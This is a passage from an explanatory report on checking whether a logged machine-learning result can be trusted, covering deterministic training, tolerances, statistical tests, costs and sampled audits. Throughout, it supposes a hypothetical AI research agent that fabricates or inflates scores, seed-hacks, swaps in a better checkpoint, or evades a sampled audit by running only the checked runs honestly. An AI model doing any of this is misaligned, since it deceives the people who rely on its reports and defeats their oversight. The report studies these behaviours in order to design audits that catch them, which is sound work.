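The 6.8 and 5.2 figures understate the slowdown because they compare 8-bit RepOps with 16-bit PyTorch. With both in 16 bits, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on one node. The figures also leave out hashing, which added about six seconds to every step because the system had to copy data off the GPUs first. With hashing, the six nodes processed 169,400 tokens a second, while PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many. At PyTorch's speed, 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days instead of 27.8. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all the added hashing time by hashing on the GPU.

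Making training repeatable also lowered the model's quality. Gensyn chose 8-bit training to avoid the even slower 16-bit version, and its training loss ended about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Most of that gap may be due to OLMo's training set being ten times larger, but Gensyn says the overhead was one reason it couldn't train for longer.

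#### How independent is the audit?

Six restarts during training partly tested Gensyn's claim. Each time, the repeated steps produced the same hashes as before. This is good evidence that the process is deterministic on Gensyn's cluster, but it doesn't test other hardware. Rhyner and colleagues, who have a competing system, note that Gensyn reports no replay on a different number of devices, although the audit depends on such a replay.

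Open-1B's researchers all work for Gensyn, so they have a commercial interest in showing that this kind of verification works. They describe Gensyn's RepOps library as proprietary. If the library contained a mistake, an auditor who used it to check Gensyn's model would get the same wrong answer. A separate implementation of the same arithmetic rules would make the check more convincing, and the rules are precise enough that someone could try to write one.

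### Sums without rounding

RepOps gets the same bits by controlling the order of rounding. CertiSum instead tries to avoid rounding during the sum, since an exact sum is the same in any order.

It relies on a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. Each number is a multiple of 0.5 between −6 and 6, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. If all the scales are equal, every product is a multiple of 0.25, and the largest is 36, or 144 quarters. The GPU adds the products in FP32, which can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. It could therefore add 116,508 of the largest possible products without rounding once:

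116,508 × 144 = 16,777,152 < 16,777,216

In practice the scales differ, which uses up some of this room. CertiSum quickly checks whether a sum could have needed rounding. If it couldn't, CertiSum keeps the GPU's normal result. Otherwise, it recalculates the sum exactly. Rhyner and colleagues estimate that 99.2% of the matrix products' outputs in one training run fitted within the limit. Still, CertiSum skips the check for about half to two-thirds of the matrix arithmetic, including attention, and goes straight to the slower exact method because the check rarely succeeds there.

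Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, first with one GPU of each brand and then with four. All the model's weights and other saved values matched at the end. With the manufacturers' ordinary software, the training loss on educational web text typically differed by 0.75% between the two brands, and at one step by 13.34%. In a separate test on AMD hardware, changing the number of GPUs four times during training didn't change any bits.

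CertiSum added 11.8–60.5% to the time for a training step with larger inputs, and up to 77.3% with smaller ones. That is much less than RepOps adds, but the test ran for only 200 steps, compared with 80,957 for Open-1B. CertiSum also can't reproduce a result that someone has already obtained in 16 bits with ordinary software. The producer has to train in 4 bits with it from the start.

### Which experiments can bear the cost?

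The slowdowns below have different baselines, so they don't give an exact ranking.

| Method | What can change without changing the bits | Reported running time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core with a fixed order | Nothing (repeats of the same setup) | 1.02× | Ordinary training |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch size, when running a finished model | 1.6–2.1×, later about 1.34× | Ordinary kernels |
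| *DeepSeek-V4* | Batch size | "Minimal", no figure | Not stated |
| Stored rounding decisions | Type of GPU | No figure; high storage cost | Not stated |
| Hawkeye | A CPU can recalculate an Nvidia GPU's matrix products | About 1× for the original run | Ordinary training or use of a model |
| RepOps, as used for Open-1B | CPU, Nvidia GPU or Apple GPU | 5.2–6.8×, or 6.7–7.2× with hashing | PyTorch in 16 bits |
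| CertiSum | AMD or Nvidia GPU, and the number of GPUs | 1.12–1.61× with larger inputs | 4-bit training without exact sums |

For the hypothetical agent, a deterministic mode is an easy choice. Its three reported runs took six GPU-hours, so even if the mode doubled the running time, it would add only six more. The owner would need to record the exact GPU model and software versions, and the evaluator would need to rent the same kind of GPU. If the agent's code then repeats exactly on that setup, a score of 84.3 where the log has 84.2 is a real discrepancy that needs explaining.

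RepOps would be harder to justify. If it slowed the agent's code as much as it slowed Open-1B on one node, the three runs would take about 41 GPU-hours, and all 200 would take about 2,720 instead of 400. The agent could search for a good method with ordinary software and use RepOps only for the final three runs. That is feasible, but it makes sense only if the evaluator can't get the same type of GPU or someone has a strong reason to demand proof.

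A sevenfold slowdown would stretch a one-month training run to seven months, which is unacceptable for most large runs. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a company can realistically train deterministically on its own cluster even at that scale. Developers who already train in 4 bits might accept CertiSum's overhead, particularly because training with CertiSum was often still faster than 16-bit training.

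Some experiments can't use these methods, whatever the budget. If an experiment measures running time, a deterministic mode changes the result. If the code calls a commercial language model, the customer can't choose the provider's kernels.

A result that repeats bit for bit can still be atypical, as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes showed. If the agent's 84.6 came from a lucky run, a deterministic re-run will give 84.6 every time, and the evaluator will still need to run other seeds to find out how lucky it was.

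## How close must a re-run come to count as a match?

A re-run must be close enough to the logged result that the claim would still hold at the far edge of the accepted range. The right tolerance (the largest difference between the logged and re-run values that still counts as a match) therefore depends on the size of the claimed effect. The hypothetical agent claims a gain of 1.07 points over its baseline. A tolerance of two points might suit another experiment, but it is too wide to check this claim.

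Most of the people who check results don't set tolerances this way. They use general rules, of which there are roughly five kinds.

### Five rules and who uses them

Some checks require a re-run to match the original bit for bit. Gensyn's auditors compare hashes of the model's state, so one changed bit is a mismatch. In climate modeling, regression tests, which check that a code edit hasn't broken anything, often rely on bit-for-bit identical output too, according to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025).

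For political science papers, Xu and Yang counted a re-run coefficient as a match if it equalled the published value after rounding to the same number of decimals. The tolerance therefore depends on how many decimals the paper prints. If it prints 84, matching results can fall anywhere in a range one point wide, but if it prints 84.27, the range is a hundredth of a point.

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATEST, a tool that tests the claims in research papers and uses rounding more cautiously. When a claim is that one printed number is larger than another, ARATEST marks the comparison inconclusive if the gap is less than half a unit in the last printed place of the less precise number. For example, 84.2 against 84 would be inconclusive because the gap of 0.2 is less than 0.5.

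One approach is to set a fixed percentage. According to secartifacts, reviewers for the privacy symposium PETS 2026 should generally consider a quantitative claim reproduced if their result is within 5% of the paper's. If something about the artifact prevents this, they can consider whether their results agree with the claim qualitatively. Miske and colleagues allowed differences of up to 15% in their category of approximate reproduction.

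A re-run can count as a match if its result falls within a statistical interval. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can re-run the code of 90 published papers and answer 181 questions about the output. The researchers ran each paper's code three times. An agent's answer is correct if it falls within a 95% prediction interval calculated from these runs, which is the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, partly because the researchers picked papers whose results had low variance.

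Under the ACM's archived badge policy, exact agreement is "not required, or even expected". The results must agree within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and the differences must not change the paper's main claims. ETAPS lists the same two conditions. To judge whether the claims still hold, a checker might ask whether an effect has the same sign, whether the methods rank in the same order, or whether a difference is still statistically significant.

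This last rule requires checkers to read a paper's claim carefully. He and colleagues discuss a paper claiming that a measure called LCA distance predicts a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images better than its ordinary accuracy does. The reported correlations support this on four image collections. On a fifth, the ranking reverses, with a correlation of 0.582 for LCA distance and 0.980 for ordinary accuracy, but the paper explicitly excludes that collection from its claim. A checker who expected the same ranking on all five would wrongly call the claim false.

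### The prediction interval for three runs

Suppose a method's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A new run Y will differ from the average X̄ of n logged runs for two reasons. The new run misses μ by chance, with variance σ², and the logged average also misses μ, with variance σ²/n. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

Var(Y − X̄) = σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

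Nobody knows σ, so the checker estimates it from the logged scores, 84.0, 84.2 and 84.6, whose average is 84.27:

s = √[((84.0 − 84.27)² + (84.2 − 84.27)² + (84.6 − 84.27)²) / 2] = 0.306

Three scores give a poor estimate of the spread. To allow for this, the checker replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, t, from Student's t distribution. For three scores it is 4.30. The 95% prediction interval is then

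X̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n) = 84.27 ± 4.30 × 0.306 × 1.155 = 84.27 ± 1.52

which runs from about 82.7 to 85.8. With ten logged scores and the same spread, t would fall to 2.26 and the interval would run from about 83.5 to 85.0.

If the three logged scores are identical, s is zero and only that same score counts as a match. CORE-Bench can therefore use one formula for all its questions, including the 164 whose answers don't vary.

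Awkwardly, the formula also makes the test easier to pass when the logged scores vary more. If the agent had logged 82, 84 and 86, the interval would run from 74 to 94, and almost any re-run would pass. Conversely, three scores that happen to fall close together give a very narrow interval, and an honest re-run may land outside it.

A checker who compares many numbers should expect some mismatches even when the logged results are correct. CORE-Bench counts a task as solved only if every answer is right. If a task had five answers that varied between runs, with independent errors, an agent that made no mistakes would pass only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. This hardly matters for CORE-Bench, which has only 17 questions with varying answers, but in a table of 50 varying scores, two or three should fall outside their 95% intervals even if all were reported correctly.

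CORE-Bench's intervals also come from the researchers' own runs, not from the numbers in the papers. That suits a test of whether an AI agent ran the code properly. But checking the logged 84.27 requires an interval built around the logged scores, as above.

### Why the claimed gain has to set the tolerance

Under the 5% rule, a re-run of the agent's method can be off by 84.27 × 0.05 = 4.2 points, so any score from about 80.1 to 88.5 counts as a match. The prediction interval is much narrower, but both ranges include the baseline's score of 83.2. If the re-run scored 83.2, the evaluator would record a match even though the claimed gain had disappeared.

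Whether a re-run passes the 5% rule also depends on how the authors phrase the result. If they report the accuracy of 84.27% as an error rate of 15.73%, 5% of that is only 0.79 points, so the rule accepts accuracies from about 83.5 to 85.1 and rejects 83.2. If they state the claim as a gain of 1.07 points, the evaluator has to find a gain between 1.02 and 1.12. Her three runs averaged 84.2, a gain of 1.0 over the published baseline, so she would have to reject a good result. The percentage rule suits measurements such as running times, where people care about ratios. It works badly for scores with a ceiling of 100 and for differences close to zero.

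A checker can make two kinds of error, rejecting honest work and accepting a false number. The table gives estimates of how often each would happen to the agent under different rules, assuming single runs of both methods have a true standard deviation of 0.3 points. In the middle column, the method's true average is 84.27. In the last column, it is 83.2, no better than the baseline.

| Rule | Honest result rejected | Nonexistent gain accepted |
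|---|---|---|
| Identical bits, on a GPU that doesn't repeat exactly | Almost always | Almost never |
| One re-run equals the logged 84.2 after rounding | About 87% | Almost never |
| One re-run within 5% of 84.27 | Almost never | Almost always |
| One re-run within the prediction interval, 82.7 to 85.8 | Almost never | About 93% |
| New method ranks above the baseline, three re-runs of each | Almost never | 50% |
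| New method significantly better at the 5% level, three re-runs of each | About 10% | 2.5% |

A 95% prediction interval limits only how often honest re-runs fail, and only on average over many different logs. The interval from this log is so wide that honest re-runs would hardly ever fail, but most false ones would pass too. When there is no gain, a re-run still has about a 50% chance of passing the ranking rule, because one of the two averages has to come out higher.

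Only the last rule keeps both errors reasonably low, and the main reason is that the evaluator re-runs the baseline too. Suppose her three baseline runs give 83.0, 83.2 and 83.4. The gain is then 84.2 − 83.2 = 1.0. Pooling the spread of both sets of runs gives a standard deviation of 0.23, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is

1.0 ± 2.78 × 0.23 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 1.0 ± 0.53

or 0.47 to 1.53. That excludes zero, although the evaluator used only three seeds for each method. With ten seeds each, and the same averages and spread, the interval would narrow to between 0.78 and 1.22. The cost would rise from 12 GPU-hours to 40, assuming that a baseline run also takes two.

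Re-running both methods also cancels the effect of any difference between the two laboratories that changes both scores equally. If the evaluator's GPU or library version lowers every score by half a point, she might get 83.7 for the new method and 82.7 for the baseline. Both are below the logged scores, but the gain is still 1.0. A difference that affects only one method doesn't cancel, so she should still check that the baseline has its proper settings.

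### Testing for agreement

Another common approach is to run a significance test on the logged and re-run scores and declare a match if it finds no significant difference. With three runs on each side, such a test can miss a real difference. Given the spread in the example, a re-run averaging 83.7 wouldn't differ significantly from the logged 84.27, even though more than half of the gain would be gone. Making fewer runs also makes the test less likely to find a difference, so a checker with less evidence is more likely to declare a match.

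Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the results match. The checker first declares a margin, the largest difference she will ignore. She then assumes that the true difference is at least that large and looks for evidence against this. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests the hypothesis that the re-run is lower than the original by the margin or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is higher by the margin or more. Both hypotheses are rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

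Suppose the margin is 0.5 points, a little under half of the claimed gain. The evaluator's average is only 0.07 below the logged one, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.56 to 0.43. Because its lower end is outside the margin, she can't yet say that the two results agree. If she made ten re-runs instead of three, with the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to between −0.39 and 0.26, and she could say that they agree.

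An author who writes that one method "performs as well as" another, without giving a margin, hasn't said what result would prove this wrong. When a paper gave no margin, He and colleagues couldn't express its claims that one method is no worse than another. ARATEST includes an equivalence check with a declared margin, for claims that changing one part of an experiment leaves a rate unchanged. If the interval from a re-run lies mostly but not entirely inside the margin, the result is neither a match nor a mismatch. He and colleagues allow for this with three verdicts: the claim holds, the claim is violated, or the result is inconclusive.

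Whether the re-run matches the log and whether there is a gain are separate questions, and ARATEST requires a separate declaration for each. The re-run could match the logged 84.27 while the baseline, properly re-run, also reaches 84.2, leaving almost no gain. Or the re-run and the baseline could both score a point lower than before, leaving the gain unchanged.

### Fixing the rule before the re-run

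Suppose a single re-run returns 83.4. This score is within 5% of the logged average, inside the prediction interval and above the baseline, but it doesn't match any logged score after rounding, and most of the claimed gain is gone. An evaluator who picks a rule after seeing this score can reach whichever verdict she prefers, perhaps without noticing, and an owner who wants to publish the agent's result will have a good argument for the 5% rule.

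Extra attempts cause the same problem. A second try helps an honest result that has a 5% chance of failing, but it also gives a false result another chance to pass. A rule that wrongly accepts a false claim 5% of the time on one attempt accepts it 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the time when the producer is allowed three attempts.

In the design by He and colleagues, the research agent writes down the quantities to compare, the cases that count and the numerical rule for a match when it states its claim. A second agent then re-runs the released code, and ARATEST freezes its plan before any run starts. The second agent's instructions forbid it to change the metric, drop a baseline or loosen the rule after a failure. The design also fixes the unit of comparison, so that one bad seed can't refute a claim about an average.

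The researchers tried six such tests on the code of two published papers, and four held. The other two revealed behavior that the papers' own evidence couldn't have shown, but both were inconclusive under the rules set in advance. It seems right to me not to call them violations, but only because changing the rules after seeing the results would have biased the tests, and anyone can still run a new test with a better rule.

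For the invented agent, a workable rule would be for the evaluator to run both methods on ten new seeds each and accept the claim if the 95% confidence interval for the gain lies wholly above 0.5 points. She would reject the claim if the interval lies wholly below 0.5, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. The 0.5 threshold can't be derived statistically because it depends on a judgment about how small a gain would still be worth having.

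### Climate models

Climate modelers had to work out tolerances early because tiny differences grow quickly in their chaotic simulations. The Community Earth System Model (CESM) repeats exactly when run on the same computer from the same starting conditions (*HECT*, 2020). But a new compiler, a new machine or a mathematically equivalent code edit changes the exact bits of the output, and modelers need to know whether it has also changed the simulated climate.

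*The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes how people used to check whether a new version of a climate model matched the old one. They typically simulated 400 years with both versions, and climate scientists compared the output. This took a lot of computing time and expert judgment, and they had to do it often because so many routine changes alter the exact bits of the output.

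The ensemble consistency test replaced this in 2015. It works in five steps:

1. The modelers run the accepted version many times, changing the starting temperatures by around 0.00000000000001 each time. The results spread out by chaos alone.
2. They average each output variable, such as rainfall or cloud cover, over the whole globe.
3. They combine related variables into a smaller number of uncorrelated components and measure how much each component varies. High rainfall and a cloudless sky might each be normal, but this step exposes the combination as odd.
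4. They run the new version three times and mark any component that falls too many standard deviations from the average.
5. The new version fails if at least three components are out of range in at least two of the three runs.

The original test used year-long simulations. Milroy, Baker and colleagues found in *Nine time steps* (2018) that nine steps of the atmosphere model, about four and a half simulated hours, were enough.

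The modelers measure the false-alarm rate directly instead of relying on a formula. They test runs of the accepted version, count how many fail, and adjust the permitted number of standard deviations until the rate is acceptable. This needs a large ensemble. With too few runs, the calculation tends to overestimate the spread of the most variable components, which hides real changes, and to underestimate the spread of the least variable ones, which causes false alarms. Price-Broncucia and colleagues point out that the two errors don't cancel out.

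The test misses changes that move a quantity around the globe without altering its average. This happened in an ocean model, where averaging erased the effect of some changes. A failure shows only that the two versions differ, not which is correct, and the new one may be closer to the physics.

Machine-learning researchers could copy this approach by running the compute-heavy reference ensemble once and then running each new version only three times. The agent in the invented example compared many ideas with one baseline. Twenty runs of that baseline would have taken 40 GPU-hours, a tenth of what the agent used in total, and would have given a decent estimate of the spread between runs for every comparison.

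### Leaderboards for training runs

Some public competitions in model training already require statistical evidence with each entry. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text (lower is better). The rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough run logs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss is 3.28 or less, so a single lucky run doesn't qualify.

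A one-sided t-test shows how many logs that might take. Suppose an entry's runs average 3.2785 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The test statistic is the distance to the target divided by the uncertainty in the average:

t = (3.28 − 3.2785) / (0.001/√n)

With five runs, t is 3.35, below the required 3.75. With eight runs and the same average, t is 4.24, above the required 3.00, so the entry qualifies. An entrant whose average is just below the target has to do more runs.

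OpenAI's Parameter Golf fixed the training time at ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs and ranked entries by how well the model predicted text. The rules, set out in Mintlify's *record submissions*, required an improvement of at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error) over the current record, at p < 0.01. The minimum gain stops someone from running a trivial improvement hundreds of times until it becomes significant, and the significance level stops a single lucky run from counting as a record. Entries that only made the same training faster didn't have to meet the statistical requirement.

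At a threshold of p < 0.01, a thousand entries with no real improvement beyond the minimum would still produce about ten false records by luck. If a re-run on fresh seeds has to pass the same test, the chance of such an entry passing both is one in 10,000. OpenAI's Parameter Golf competition received more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that OpenAI independently reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard, but not how close the re-runs had to come.

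Logs from the entrant are weaker evidence because the entrant chooses which ones to send. Trying many seeds and reporting the best is called seed hacking, and under Parameter Golf's rules it may lead to disqualification. Prime Intellect, a company that has set AI agents to work on the speedrun, says that results in one of its tracks must exceed a statistical noise floor for this reason. An agent can try a hundred seeds overnight, so a rule that only discourages the practice probably isn't enough.

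### Should a match have to be exact?

Some people think that any tolerance helps cheats. Suppose the invented agent had added a point to each of its three scores, nearly doubling its claimed gain. The prediction interval would also move up a point, to between 83.7 and 86.8. An honest re-run at 84.27 would fall inside it, and the evaluator would confirm the inflated number. If she could demand identical bits, she would catch the fraud at once. EigenAI's byte-by-byte comparison and Gensyn's published hashes are attractive for this reason, since both are meant for outsiders checking a computation they didn't see, run by someone who may have had a reason to cut corners.

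The opposing view is that a result which needs identical bits is too fragile to matter. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) calls a bit-for-bit test of CESM "not useful" because legitimate changes to the model also alter the bits. Price-Broncucia and colleagues expect exact agreement to become even harder, and perhaps impossible, as more climate code moves to GPUs. In machine learning, Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes could shift the final accuracy by more than a tenth of a point. On this view, the last digit of 84.2 doesn't describe the agent's method and won't matter to anyone who adopts it.

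A bit-for-bit match does not rule out tampering, because it shows only that the score came from the given code, data and seed. An agent could run the baseline on 200 seeds, pick the best result and present it as a new method. If the baseline's scores average 83.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 200 would typically be about 84.0. A re-run would reproduce that score exactly, even though the 0.8-point lead over the baseline would be entirely luck.

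Exact agreement is useful even when nobody cares about the last digit, because a tolerance could hide a real change in the code or the machine. Judging from Altuntas and colleagues, climate modelers have kept their exact tests for this reason. They use them where they can, and turn to statistics when a new compiler or machine makes exact agreement impossible.

The two kinds of match are evidence for different things, so the agent's owner might reasonably ask for both. If the code has a deterministic mode, repeating the three logged seeds on the same type of GPU shows whether the log is genuine, and takes six GPU-hours plus any slowdown from that mode. Twenty runs on new seeds, ten for each method, show whether the gain is real and take another 40 GPU-hours. If he can do only one, the new seeds are the better choice, since a genuine log of a lucky run is of very little use to him.

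## What does a re-run cost, and when is re-running a part enough?

Checking a paper for a political science journal takes a person six to eight hours and very little computing. For a machine-learning experiment, the computing alone can cost from a few dollars to tens of thousands. Re-running a part is enough if it covers every number the claim depends on. If the evaluator also wants to trust the rest of the log, she has to re-run a random sample of the other runs.

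### What people's time costs

Eubank (2016), who checked papers for the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* from 2012 to 2015, estimates in *Lessons from a Decade of Replications* that each check took about six hours of labor and cost about $180. These were basic checks that the code ran, that a reader could find the results in the output, and that those results matched the paper. Rebuilding each paper's analysis from its methods section, or reading the code line by line, would have cost too much.

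Only 4 of 24 packages passed this basic check without needing changes, and 14 of the papers contained results that differed from the output of their own code. Some differences were rounding errors, but others were wrong signs on coefficients or wrong observation counts.

The *American Journal of Political Science* spent an average of eight person-hours per paper on re-running the analyses and preparing the files for the archive. That figure dates from May 2017 and appears in Inside Higher Ed's *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?*, which the journal's editor wrote with two data specialists. Whole Tale's *Political Science* gives roughly six hours as of 2019 and reports that only 10% of submissions passed without revision.

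Authors probably notice the delay more than the labor. The check delayed publication by a median of 53 days in 2017, and Science Editor (2019) gives an average of 50–65 days. The journal's checkers took a median of 20 days to send their first report. Authors spent much of the remaining time correcting their files, which they had to resubmit 1.7 times on average.

The American Economic Association (AEA) checks more papers than either journal, and its staffing gives a rough idea of the hours. Vilhuber and colleagues report that 15 to 20 students were active in a typical week, each limited to 10 hours in term time, and that the lab received 529 requests in a year. If the students worked their full 10 hours all year round, that would be

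(15 to 20) × 10 × 52 / 529 ≈ 15 to 20 hours per request

or about $200 to $265 at the students' starting wage of $13.45 an hour. The real figure could be lower, because students don't always work the maximum, or higher, because they can work longer in vacations. One reason it exceeds the political science figures may be that the students also trace where every dataset came from, which is one of their longest tasks. The estimate leaves out the supervisors' time and the computing, which Cornell provides free.

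Conferences spread the work over more people. EuroSys aims for three or four evaluators per artifact, so if each spent eight hours, one artifact would take 24 to 32 person-hours.

The time authors spend preparing for a re-run is the hardest part to estimate. De Viti and colleagues heard at their panel that it could take months, but that was an impression from a discussion. Eubank's requirements give some idea of the work. Authors had to describe every file, say which code produced each table, and list everywhere they set a random seed. They also had to include copies of nearly all the add-on software, because some packages had stopped working when an online library changed between submission and review. Much of this is easy to record during the research but tedious to reconstruct afterwards, so an author who keeps good records from the start will spend much less time on it.

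### Computing and agent fees

Most social science code runs quickly. In Xu and Yang's automated re-runs of political science papers, the median paper took under 10 minutes, including the time to download the files and compare the results. The most complex took up to about an hour, though the workflow couldn't handle very heavy computations.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured the cost of having AI agents do more than a plain re-run. For each of ten papers from a management journal, the agents reproduced the main estimate and then tried many alternative analyses to see whether the conclusion held. The fees ranged from $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time. A plain re-run should cost less, since it needs none of the alternative analyses. But Gao and Xiao chose papers whose packages allowed the main estimate to be reproduced, so the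 fees don't show what a broken package would cost. The fees also exclude the time people spent reviewing the agents' work.

| Check | Labor per paper | Other measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, 2012–2015 | About 6 hours ($180) | Not given |
| *American Journal of Political Science*, 2017 | 8 hours | Median delay of 53 days |
| AEA, 2021–2022 | 15–20 student hours per request (estimated from staffing) | Computing donated by Cornell |
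| Xu and Yang's automated workflow | Human review of failures only | Median running time under 10 minutes |
| Gao and Xiao's agents | Human oversight, hours not given | Median fee of $56 |

Repeating a full training run can be expensive. Training Open-1B, which Gensyn built for outside auditors, took 48 GPUs 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary by provider and GPU type, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, repeating the whole run would cost about $96,000. Repeating one of its 80,957 steps would take a single GPU about 15 minutes and cost 75 cents.

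### Pricing the invented project

At the same assumed price, re-running all 200 of the invented agent's experiments would take 400 GPU-hours and cost $1,200, while re-running the three reported ones would cost $18. If the evaluator needs eight hours to set up the runs and compare the results, her time costs $240 at the $30 an hour implied by Eubank's figures. For a small check, she should therefore consider labor costs before compute costs.

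Once the code works on her machine, each extra run costs $6. Three runs would cost $258 in total, and 20 would cost $360. This assumes that all 200 experiments use much the same code. If the agent wrote a new script for every idea, the evaluator would have to set up each one separately, and labor could easily cost more than computing even if she re-ran all 200.

Suppose she re-runs a random 20 of the 200, which takes 40 GPU-hours. If the agent fabricated ten of the 200 results, she may or may not pick one of them. The chance that she misses the first fabricated run is 180/200, since 180 runs are outside her sample. If she misses it, 179 of the other 199 runs are outside the sample, so the chance that she also misses the next one is 179/199. Continuing through all ten gives

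P(miss all ten) = 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × … × 171/191 = 0.34

so she picks at least one with a probability of 66%. If the agent fabricated only one result, the chance is 20/200, or 10%.

The table compares this sample with other choices, assuming that the evaluator always recognizes a fabricated result when she re-runs it. In the last two columns, the fabricated results could be anywhere among the 200.

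| Runs she repeats | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 | Catches at least one if all three reported results are false | If any ten results are false | If any one result is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three reported runs | 6 | $18 | 100% | 14% | 1.5% |
| A random 20 | 40 | $120 | 27% | 66% | 10% |
| A random 51 | 102 | $306 | 59% | 95% | 26% |
| All 200 | 400 | $1,200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the agent invented only the three scores it reported, re-running a random sample of 20 runs would miss all of them 73% of the time. Re-running those three is certain to expose them and takes less than a sixth of the compute. An agent trying to look successful also has more reason to falsify its reported scores than the score of an abandoned idea. The evaluator should therefore start with the reported scores, including the baseline's, since the claimed gain depends on both. With three runs of each method,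 that takes 12 GPU-hours.

If she has 40 GPU-hours in total, she could use the other 28 to re-run 14 of the remaining 194 runs, chosen at random. If ten of those 194 results were fabricated, she would have a 54% chance of picking at least one. That is less than 66%, but she would also have checked every number behind the claim.

If the agent's owner only wants to know whether the new method works, new seeds are a better use of the money. Re-running a random sample of results is more useful if the owner plans to rely on the other results, for instance to decide which ideas to abandon, or is deciding how far to trust the agent's next log.

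If all 20 re-run results match the log, the owner can fairly conclude that the agent didn't fabricate results on a large scale, but not that it fabricated none. Even if 26 of the 200 results were false, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

#### False alarms in a sample

The 66% figure holds only if a false result is easy to recognize, and it isn't when honest runs vary. Suppose the evaluator recognizes a fabricated score only half the time, because the other half happen to be close to what the code produces. Her chance of catching at least one of the ten falls to about 40%.

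She also has to avoid accusing an honest agent. If she flags every re-run that falls outside a 95% interval, the chance that 20 honest results produce at least one flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. That is close to the chance of picking a fabricated run when ten runs are fabricated, so she could conclude very little from a single flag.

A 99.9% interval cuts the risk of a false alarm to 2%. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the logged score and the re-run would have to differ by about 1.4 points before the reviewer flagged them, so smaller fabrications would often go undetected. The reviewer avoids this problem if the agent used a deterministic mode.

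The agent should hand over all its logs, or at least their hashes, before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could learn which 20 runs the evaluator will re-run and carry out only those properly.

### Cheaper checks and what they miss

**Last-mile reproduction** takes almost no computing, but it gives no evidence that a model produced the saved answers. Eubank's journal required authors to submit the code that computed the paper's main results, not just a file of finished results and code to format it. They could leave out code that downloaded public data, but they had to supply the original variables and the code that transformed them. This seems a sensible cutoff, because errors in recoding data are common and easy to check for.

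A journal can also do a lighter check on less important papers. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Preparing Replication Packages for 2026 AEA Papers and Proceedings* (2026), papers in that collection get a more limited check than the association's peer-reviewed articles. Their authors must still fully comply with the data and code policy, so a reader can do the full check later. The lighter check noticeably reduces the lab's work, since these papers account for 573 of the 4,470 reports that the AEA Data Editor says the lab has prepared.

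An evaluator can scale down an experiment in two ways. She can train on a tenth of the data or train a smaller model, which shows that the code runs and learns something. But the original log has no score to compare with the result, and a method that does better than another at a small scale may do worse at full size. Alternatively, she can start the original experiment and stop after 12 minutes of the two hours. If the agent logged its progress, she can compare the early values directly. She must keep the settings of the full run, because many programs gradually reduce the size of the training steps on a schedule that depends on the planned length. A program set to train for only 12 minutes would reduce them much faster and give different values from the start. Stopping early saves 90% of the computing but leaves the final score unchecked.

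**Fewer seeds** save money but make the result less precise. The smallest version, one seed of each method, takes 4 GPU-hours. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.83 points for the gain, and halving the interval takes four times as many runs. The evaluator must also already know the standard deviation, because she can't estimate it from one seed. A single run is therefore a reasonable check for a fabricated score but a poor test of a one-point gain.

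### Replaying segments between checkpoints

If the agent saved checkpoints, the evaluator can load one, train until the next, and check whether her model matches the saved one. Suppose each two-hour run saved its state at the start and then every 12 minutes, which divides it into ten segments. Replaying one random segment from each of the 200 runs would take 200 × 0.2 = 40 GPU-hours, the same as re-running 20 complete experiments.

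This is a better use of the 40 hours for catching some kinds of cheating. If the agent never carried out ten of the runs and has no genuine checkpoints for them, she would catch all ten. If it trained honestly but swapped in a better model at one point in each of ten runs, she would have a 10% chance of choosing the right segment in each run, and a 65% chance of catching at least one. She can also replay all ten segments of a suspicious run in parallel on ten GPUs and finish in 12 minutes, though this still uses two GPU-hours.

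Short segments also let the evaluator demand closer agreement, because rounding differences have less time to grow in 12 minutes than in two hours. But they require more storage. Ten segments in each of 200 runs require more than 2,000 checkpoints, which would take up over a terabyte at 500 MB each. This option is available only if the agent saved the checkpoints during the original run.

#### Proof-of-learning

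In 2021, Jia and colleagues turned segment replay into a formal scheme called proof-of-learning, meant to let a developer prove that it had trained a model rather than stolen it. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and records which data went into each step. The verifier repeats some of the segments between checkpoints and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones. Ordinary GPUs don't reproduce results exactly, so she accepts a segment if the distance is below a set threshold.

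To save work, the verifier concentrates on the segments in which the weights changed most. A thief has the finished weights but no training history, so he has to invent a path to them from random starting weights. The scheme's designers expected a false path to contain at least one unusually large jump, and thought inventing a convincing path would take at least as much computation as honest training.

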